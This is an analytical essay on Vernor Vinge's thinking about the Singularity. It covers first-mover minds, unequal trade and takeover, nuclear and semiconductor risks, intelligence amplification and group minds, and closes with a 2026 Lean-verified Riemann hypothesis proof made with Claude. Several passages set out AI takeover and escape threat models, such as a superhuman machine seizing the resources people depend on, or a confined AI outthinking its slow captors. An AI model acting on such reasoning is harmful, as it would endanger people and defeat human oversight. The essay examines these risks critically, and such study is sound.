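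By 2011 he was emphasizing the better side of human behavior. He told Gizmodo that economics had taught people to trust strangers thousands of miles away, and that the next step might be friendship between species. "For a critter at the top of the food chain, we're actually pretty nice," he said, though people's treatment of pigs arguably contradicts this. The two remarks are compatible only if the way people treat one another is a better guide than the way they treat animals to how a superhuman mind would treat people.

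In 2012, the path that frightened Vinge most was Digital Gaia, the world of networked objects. He worried as much about how strange that world could become as about malice. At the Singularity Summit, he held up a pen and pointed out that everyone knew what would happen if he let go of it, and that the doors at the end of the room would still be there after his talk. Once physical objects were all part of a thinking network, he feared, reality would have "all the firm respectable stability that we currently associate with financial markets." Traders who game a market can crash prices, and someone who gamed this network might affect physical objects such as the doors. He admitted that he had no opinion about how to fix financial markets and even less of one about how to deal with Digital Gaia.

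### Whether the first mover would eliminate the rest

Vinge's most developed reason for optimism was an argument about first movers, the first kinds of superhuman mind to appear. He had long compared the Singularity to the rise of humans, but in notes for the 2010 conference on applied AI he suggested another precedent, the Cambrian Explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. That took millions of years, and he thought the coming era could produce as much variety in decades. The question was whether the first movers would prevent the other possible kinds of mind from existing.

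Vinge thought the first minds to reach the Singularity would treat their competitors better than earlier first movers had. He told the Summit that first movers in biology had "done terrible things to their potential competitors," and he told Marshall of the suspicion that modern humans were first movers who had eliminated the other kinds of human, except for some interbreeding. But over the last couple of thousand years, he argued, technology and markets had enriched people by letting them cooperate and use their different abilities. Minds that had reached the Singularity by different paths might think very differently, and so have even more to offer one another. "The costs of living are low and the profit from cooperation is very high," he said.

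At the Summit he added that there was a good chance the first mover would be humanity itself, working through the Internet. He didn't expect humanity in that role to wipe out the machines, because people can't resist tinkering with them, and he thought it would be well placed to guide whatever came next. When an audience member asked how people working together this way would reduce the risks of the other paths in practice, Vinge said he was tempted not to answer. He suggested that working this out was one of the things people needed a group mind for.

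The argument rests on a sound economic principle, that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can produce 100 designs or 100 repairs an hour, and a person can produce 1 design or 10 repairs. The machine gives up one design for every repair it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design. If the person makes 10 repairs and the machine gives 5 designs in exchange, the person has 5 designs instead of 1, and the machine has 5 more designs than if it had made the repairs itself.

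But the machine could also take the land and energy that support the person. If these could run a second machine, the first would gain 100 designs an hour by taking them and only 5 by trading. This difference grows as the machine gets further ahead. The markets that Vinge admired developed among people of roughly similar ability, and he told Marshall that humans were "a very homogeneous lot." Cooperation between very unequal species looks more like farming, in which cattle's usefulness to people has not given them good lives.

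His remark about the low cost of living is a partial answer. If energy and space are so plentiful that nobody would miss what people use, a machine has little reason to take it. But this holds only while energy and space remain plentiful, and minds that can copy themselves could use them up quickly. Vinge also thought minds could be much faster and larger outside biology, and said more than once that, in this context, biology "doesn't have legs." His view implies that what people have to trade should lose value.

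Vinge also argued that machines should want people around even if people weren't productive. He said that living things depend on one another, and thought machines might never cure some of their deficiencies compared with biological life. Even if they did, they should still want people around, because disasters can happen to anyone and "Humans are the all-purpose backup." This was his reply to Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had warned in 2000 that the future might not need people. In Stewart Brand's summary of the 2007 Long Now talk, Vinge's reason was that human minds can work without massive connectivity. His optimism about recovery from disasters lends the argument some support. He told Lightspeed that survivors of a collapse would know that advanced technology was possible and could mine the ruins of cities for metal, so some regions might recover nineteenth-century technology within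 a lifetime.

The backup argument is the best answer he gave to the problem of unequal trade, since insurance can be worth having even if it produces nothing. But a machine might need only a few thousand survivors on a reserve as a backup, and a sufficiently capable one might prefer to build a tougher backup of its own. The machine also has to be farsighted enough to want insurance. Brand asked how long AIs would be smart enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them. Vinge joked, "About four hours," but that would be long enough for them to do it.

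Vinge seems to have known the argument was incomplete. In 2010 he wrote that the most important issue for long-term optimism might be what the "unit of natural selection" would be in the new era. Animals compete largely as separate individuals. If minds can merge, divide and share memories, it is unclear what would compete with what, or whether "first mover" would still mean a single rival with its own interests. He left the question open, adding that people might have to create the answer.

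### Nuclear war, tyranny and failing chips

Vinge thought other dangers were more urgent than superhuman AI. When IT World Canada asked about a "Terminator" scenario, he called it conceivable but said that thermonuclear war and some kinds of biological warfare were simpler, more likely and probably more deadly. He told Reason that the most likely existential threat was nuclear war between states, especially under mutually assured destruction, in which each side deters the other by being able to destroy it. He said people were so worried about nuclear terrorism that they forgot how narrowly they had survived the years from 1970 to 1990. He thought terrorism might become an existential threat later, when technology put the power to devastate continents "at the fingertips of anyone having a bad hair day."

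In *MADness*, an essay for Edge, Vinge (2013) explained why he ranked nuclear war first. Many people fear that cheap weapons will let a few "Breakers" destroy what many more "Makers" have built. Under mutually assured destruction (MAD), hundreds of thousands of the best Makers work on the destruction themselves, funded by the most powerful countries. Their weapons also depend on automatic systems that act faster than people can think. He considered the twentieth century's survival "more a matter of luck than wisdom," and urged people to study how the First World War began and to resist claims that MAD was safe.

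Vinge ranked threats by likelihood multiplied by destructiveness. By that measure, a 10% chance of losing half of humanity is as bad as a 5% chance of losing everyone, so an AI disaster could be less likely than nuclear war and still rank as high. He gave no figures for either threat. Since he thought the consequences of superhuman intelligence were essentially unknowable, he had little basis for ranking them below nuclear war, which he understood well. A military arms race could also lead to either nuclear war or a hard takeoff.

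Vinge also worried about governments, telling *Reason* that they would have a very hard time blocking the Singularity but might manage to pervert it. One of the four scenarios in his USENIX talk was "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement," in which computers let the state monitor and control almost everything. He said this needed only a few more years of better hardware and some "spectacular (and malignant)" software. He saw pressure for such controls from Hollywood, writers' unions and moral campaigners as well as officials.

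He still expected freedom to win. He argued that a modern economy needs millions of happy, creative people, so even a controlling government has to give them the illusion of freedom. To work properly, that illusion may have to become very close to real freedom. In an interview with John Moravec he was less sure, saying that "the jury is still out" on whether computers favored tyranny or liberty, though he was betting on liberty. Superhuman AI weakens his case considerably, because if machines can do the creative work, a government no longer needs free citizens for it.

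The other danger he thought people neglected was dependence on semiconductors. In the USENIX scenario "The Machines Stop," civilization loses its computers because nearly everything depends on chips that share the same weaknesses. The obvious threat was an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can burn out electronics over a wide area, but the similarity of the chips also worried him in principle. He doubted that software alone would cause a complete failure as long as people used many different kinds. Cheap chips in ordinary goods were an economic miracle, and he thought people would happily ignore a catastrophic risk they couldn't measure if the rewards kept growing.

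Vinge wanted open discussion of the threat and support for hobbyists who work without semiconductors. He wrote that they wouldn't save a large number of lives but "might save civilization." When McCauley asked in 2009 what he wished interviewers would ask him about, he named planning for the failure of networks and embedded systems. Such planning bears on his hope that machines would keep people as a backup, because people who can't get food or water without working chips would be a poor backup for a machine civilization.

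### Settlements off Earth

In his Long Now notes, Vinge called self-sufficient settlements off Earth humanity's best hope for long-term survival. They would protect people against a disaster that destroyed life on one planet, but he also wanted to learn from them. Nobody knows how dangerous mutually assured destruction is, or how quickly a civilization can recover from collapse, because people have only one civilization to observe. Vinge compared this with medicine, where one person can't tell which diet is risky, but the Framingham study can offer guidance because it has followed the health of thousands of people for decades. Hundreds of settlements exchanging their histories by radio over the centuries could offer similar guidance about civilizations.

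The main obstacle was the price of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram. Vinge opposed any major program of human spaceflight that did not aim to cut this at least tenfold. He suggested prizes, and guaranteed orders from governments or large companies for anyone who could launch at a set price. He feared that a military arms race was the most likely way to get cheap launches, and strongly advised against it.

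Cheap access to space would also be dangerous. An object in low orbit moves at about 7.8 kilometers per second, so each kilogram carries roughly seven times the energy of a kilogram of TNT, and about 2,000 tonnes carries as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. Vinge told Lightspeed that objects used as weapons in this way could do harm at least on the scale of a city, and that a diverted asteroid could threaten everyone on Earth. He accepted what he hoped would be a small short-term risk for the sake of much greater safety later.

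In the Long Now notes, Vinge wrote that he was not suggesting space settlements as "an alternative to, or evasion of, the Singularity." He thought they would probably matter in a Singularity too, though in ways nobody could conceive. He didn't explain why they would fail as an escape, but his argument about nuclear war suggests a reason. Distance protects people only if they have spread farther than the danger can reach. Unlike a bomb, a program could reach Mars by radio, over the network that the settlers used to compare their histories.

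## His hopes for intelligence amplification and networked humanity

### Why he wanted to steer the change

Vinge didn't think people could escape the Singularity by leaving Earth, and he saw little chance of preventing it. In the 1993 essay, he argued that progress toward superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government was "in deadly fear of it," because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such things "merely assures that someone else will get them first." He later told Marshall that no tyranny could prevent it either, and that only nuclear war or something equally destructive could "stop or slow this progress."

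He also thought that suppressing technology would do harm. In their 2008 conversation, Orban suggested that political opposition to genetically modified food in Europe and stem cell research in the United States had only moved the work to places harder to control. Vinge agreed that this usually happens. He said the technology goes to "certain categories of elites or the military," and the planning to self-appointed experts who are "often self-selected for incompetence."

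This argument is strongest against a ban on better computing in general, since almost everyone benefits from better computing. It is weaker against a rule that delays only the largest AI training runs, because such a rule would preserve most of those benefits, and a building full of chips is easier to find than a programmer with a workstation. Vinge's point that rival countries have a motive to cheat applies to any rule.

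Vinge also doubted that people could build a superhuman machine and keep it under control. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and examining their results before using them. In the 1993 essay, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of thinking for the prisoner would last about 32 seconds for the captors, so the prisoner would probably find a way out. He didn't trust built-in rules either, because any rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less capable than one without them, and competition would favor the more dangerous machine.

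The remaining option was to take part. Vinge wrote that even the largest avalanche starts with something small and that people had "the freedom to establish initial conditions," though he admitted that they might not know which nudge was the right one.

### The case for joining people to computers

Vinge most often recommended intelligence amplification (IA) as a way of taking part. In his notes for the 2005 Accelerating Change conference, he argued that nobody needed to start a new movement, because thousands of researchers were already working on IA, including many who never thought about the Singularity. Better tools would help them keep up as machines improved. He conceded that this "might not slow the transition," but said it could allow people some thought and control during it. The Internet could also let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow events and perhaps give "safe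 counsel."

In 1993 he had also expected IA to be much easier than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved." He thought adding to a working mind ought to be easier than figuring out what a mind is and then building one. This looks like a poor guess today, since developers have built powerful AI without first figuring out what a mind is. They could do so because training produces much of the necessary structure.

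Using a computer does not by itself make someone superhuman, and Vinge told Marshall that people could argue about how close the connection had to be. At the 2012 Singularity Summit, he suggested a standard he called an "extreme UI" (user interface). A person using one would look much like anyone else, and its help would arrive as quickly and conveniently as the person's own thoughts. He said he could already pass for an expert on cinema if nobody could see or hear him typing. With an extreme UI, he could answer about as fast as other people remember things.

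Vinge liked the novelist David Brin's picture of where this would lead. He told Lightspeed that the computer would become what Brin called a "neo-neocortex," an extra layer on top of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of a person's thinking. In Vinge's paraphrase, the computer would supply the processing power and the human part the desires and goals. At the Summit he said that people would do what they have always been best at, "and that is wanting things," which got a laugh.

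If people do the wanting but the computer selects which options they see, they have less control than it seems. Someone who asks for a cure for a disease and gets four possible research plans has chosen the goal, but may not know what the computer left out or why. Vinge raised a version of this problem in 1993, when he complained that decision-support programs were too much like oracles. He wanted users to guide the program as much as it informed them.

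Hans Moravec's plan to "ride that curve" was more ambitious, because people would understand the change as well as choose its goals. But it would work only if their intelligence rose as fast as the hardware improved, and much of the case for intelligence amplification depends on whether that is possible.

### Mike Gannis's objection

Vinge's friend Mike Gannis thought that enhanced humans might be more dangerous than machines. In Vinge's paraphrase, people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in the backs of their brains, while machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. Gannis would say that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and then he would pat himself on the chest.

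Vinge called this a valid objection, apart from the last part. He had raised it himself in 1993, when he wrote that IA for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite" and that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than "one based on fang and talon." He had hoped his discussion of IA would reveal some clearly safer approaches, but reported that it had not.

In 2005 he suggested two ways to reduce the danger. He said people should strongly encourage public research on IA, since nobody could ban secret military work on it. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit from it, because humanity as a whole was already a source of greater-than-human wisdom. He later told Marshall that humans had "a lot of potential for moral improvement." Although the idea of an enhanced elite unsettled him, he was fairly relaxed about it, telling Orban that people getting smarter along with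 their machines would probably be more benign than most past elites.

Wide access prevents one small group from having all the power, but it also gives that power to a larger number of dangerous people. Suppose one person in a million would use it to destroy as much as possible. If 1,000 people are enhanced, the chance that the group includes such a person is about 0.1%. If a billion are, there will be about 1,000 of them. Vinge knew this problem well, since he often said that breaking things is easier than making them. His answer has to be that the other enhanced people can stop those 1,000, which depends on whether defense is easier than attack for the technology in question.

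Gannis's contrast between humans and machines has also become less sharp. Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, including a great deal about revenge, deceit and war. These systems have no evolutionary history of their own, but they are hardly designed from scratch in the sense Gannis meant.

By 2010 Vinge had narrowed his claim. In notes for that year's conference on applied AI, he observed that many enthusiasts saw intelligence amplification (IA) as a safe and comforting path. He didn't think extreme IA would be "especially safe" if it happened abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded." But it could happen gradually. IA is therefore least reassuring in a hard takeoff, when people would need the most help.

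### Whether people could keep up

Vinge told IT World Canada in 2007 that he didn't believe biology could keep up with hardware in the long run. Yet right after making a similar point to Marshall, he said the "great virtue" of the human-centered paths was that they let people guide the transition and ensure that both physical humans and "minds of a human kind" survive it.

The two statements are consistent if guidance is needed only for a while. In 2010 he wrote that people and their near-term enhancements were in a position to "keep up with early events, perhaps even influence them." IA would give people a say at the beginning, and they would have to hope that their early decisions would last.

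Competition could shorten even that period. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with machines working for 90 of them and people spending the other 10 deciding what to do next. If the machines become 100 times faster, the project still takes almost 11 days because people still need 10. A rival whose machines also make the decisions, 100 times faster than people, would finish in one day. Vinge's argument against built-in rules also applies to human guidance. If guidance slows a project down, competition favors projects that do without it.

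People could try to keep up by replacing more and more of the biological part. Vinge took this possibility seriously, mostly when he talked about living forever. He told Lightspeed he was sure he understood the fertilized egg he came from as well as it had ever understood itself, but that it didn't understand him very well. In 1993 he asked what "fellow-feeling" a mind that had grown enormously could have with the soul it started as. If an enhanced person becomes that different, a successor to humans will be in charge, but it may not care much about ordinary humans.

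IA on its own therefore delays the loss of human guidance more than it prevents it. The delay could still be very valuable, because a few extra years in which people understand their machines might be enough to discover that a design is dangerous, or to build successors that keep treating people well. But Vinge never explained how early decisions would bind minds that later surpassed the people who made them.

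### Group minds

Vinge's other hope was for large numbers of people working together. He had sketched the idea long before in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* (Vinge, 1996), an essay for a British science fiction convention. He described how bacteria exchange genes across very different types, so that the losers of a competition often contribute to later solutions. Corporations do something similar when they merge, split up and take over one another's knowledge. He imagined a network of billions of minds that could combine to work on a very hard problem, then separate into smaller ones when that was more efficient.

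For years, though, Vinge dismissed the idea that ordinary people would matter in the long run. In his 2012 talk at Singularity University, quoted at length in *Vernor Vinge on Technological Unemployment* (Perry, 2013), he said he changed his mind because no machine yet had a human being's intellectual ability, while the world already had an "installed base" of seven billion human minds, most of them self-sustaining. According to *Vernor Vinge on Group Minds*, a blog post by the talk's host, he suggested that tools for combining human thinking might offer a path to the Singularity that was "more probably benign."

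Much of the talk was a taxonomy of online groups. Vinge (2010) had tried an earlier version in notes for the C5 conference, where he treated such groups as new kinds of animals. He classified them by features such as size, lifespan, how fast they can change their goals, who governs them, how quickly they recruit, and whether they steal, kill or blow things up. He called a group's official purpose "perhaps the least important attribute," since some groups might be puppets run by others. In 2012 he added whether a group forms from the top down or the bottom up, and what motivates people to join.

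One of his examples was Foldit, an online game in which players work out how proteins fold. In his terms, it is a top-down group with a narrow goal, and people join because it is fun. He told the Summit that the game had revealed a few players with no training in biology who could see how a protein would fold better than trained molecular biologists, and whom no employer would have known to hire. Other projects benefited from having many volunteers. He said that when astronomers opened some of their data to the public, volunteers finished in 100 hours an analysis that was supposed to take about a year.

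He also hoped that group minds would give people work. He said he had been "in a tailspin" until about six weeks before the talk about what would happen to people who could no longer compete with machines. He then pictured an economy in which "bright little sparks" of human insight were separated by vast stretches of problems that computers could solve. He thought networks could direct people to the sparks, which might sustain employment for fifteen or twenty years. Perry pointed out that Wikipedia and Foldit don't pay their contributors, and that more of the sparks might go out over time.

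Vinge also saw risks for the people inside a group. He imagined software that would advise people on everyday decisions, supporting both fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, a distinction he took from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He asked whether this software would suppress human intelligence, and argued that on the whole it would do the opposite. That is plausible for someone who checks the advice, but a person who always follows it will get little practice at slow thinking and may not notice when the advice is bad.

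He worried, however, that people would outsource their moral responsibility along with their calculations. Bruce Sterling's "Maneki Neko," a story he often cited, shows how this could happen. In the story, a network sends its members requests to do small favors for strangers. Each favor seems harmless to the person doing it, and nobody has to decide whether the combined effect is right.

### The public against the elites

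Group minds were also part of Vinge's case against bans. He argued that suppression would leave dangerous technology to soldiers and self-appointed experts, and he thought the connected public was better qualified to manage it. He told Orban that hundreds of millions of people were online, that almost all of them were "persons of goodwill," and that together they had more wisdom and intelligence than any elite, even one chosen for being smart. In *A singularity sensation*, a 2012 interview with Costello, he said that large populations coordinating among themselves were a resource that "trumps all institutional intellectual resources."

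He had some evidence that large groups could withstand abuse. In the C5 notes he admitted that ten years earlier he would probably have expected vandals to cripple something like Wikipedia, and he called its success so far remarkable. But he listed misinformation, infiltration and hijacking among the weaknesses of such groups. He described one kind of group as "very dangerous", a nationalist movement in a large country, cut off from the rest of the world's network. A government might encourage such a movement, which could then override the government's original policies.

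The public could have more wisdom than an elite and still be unable to use it in time. Foldit works because a computer can score each player's protein, and the astronomy projects worked because people could divide the images among themselves. Deciding whether to halt an AI project has neither advantage, because nobody can score the options beforehand and people who disagree about them cannot each halt part of the project. AI companies also keep much of what they know about their strongest systems to themselves, so the public can't weigh that evidence.

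Speed makes this worse, because an election takes months and a hard takeoff might be over within days. Vinge's most practical answer was the "analyst pool," a network of specialists who advise a small team in real time, with procedures for quickly swapping experts in and out. He suggested nuclear power plant managers as possible users. Such a pool might well help a laboratory in an emergency, but it is closer to a well-organized elite, and Vinge acknowledged that it isn't really a form of populism. The broad public is better suited to the slower task of deciding in advance what the specialists may do and when they must stop.

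### The Riemann hypothesis

Vinge gave Marshall an example of how a Singularity that grew out of IA might feel. Someone might wake up knowing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and find it no harder to follow than "balancing your cheque book" had been a few weeks before.

The real proof came on November 20, 2026, from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that Alpöge did not publish a paper in English. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas.

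At first the collaboration looked much like Brin's picture. Alpöge supplied the desire, having secretly planned since student days to work on the problem. Alpöge also saw how to combine two different ideas in a simplified setting, and guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem. Later the roles changed, and Claude supplied ideas as well as processing power. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote, and described dozens of moments when Claude's mathematics was astonishing.

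Vinge had imagined a person whose understanding grew until the proof was easy, but here the proof came first and people still have to understand it. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Reading one at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. Alpöge expected the argument to become much simpler, and promised to "do my best to understand" it.

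Mathematicians are now using AI to catch up. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) wrote *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page guide, with the help of three AI systems. The guide is unfinished, and its account of the main inequality still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. This work is IA in Vinge's sense, since people are using computers to understand something they otherwise couldn't.

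The proof also shows a way for people to keep some control without understanding everything. They could trust the result because they had stated exactly what they wanted proved, and independent programs could check that Claude's proof proved exactly that. This method works for a theorem, but nobody can yet write down "this AI will treat people well" precisely enough for a computer to check.

It is hard to tell from one case how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. Torres notes that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Expert guidance may still help with the hardest problems, but AI can already do a lot of mathematics without it.
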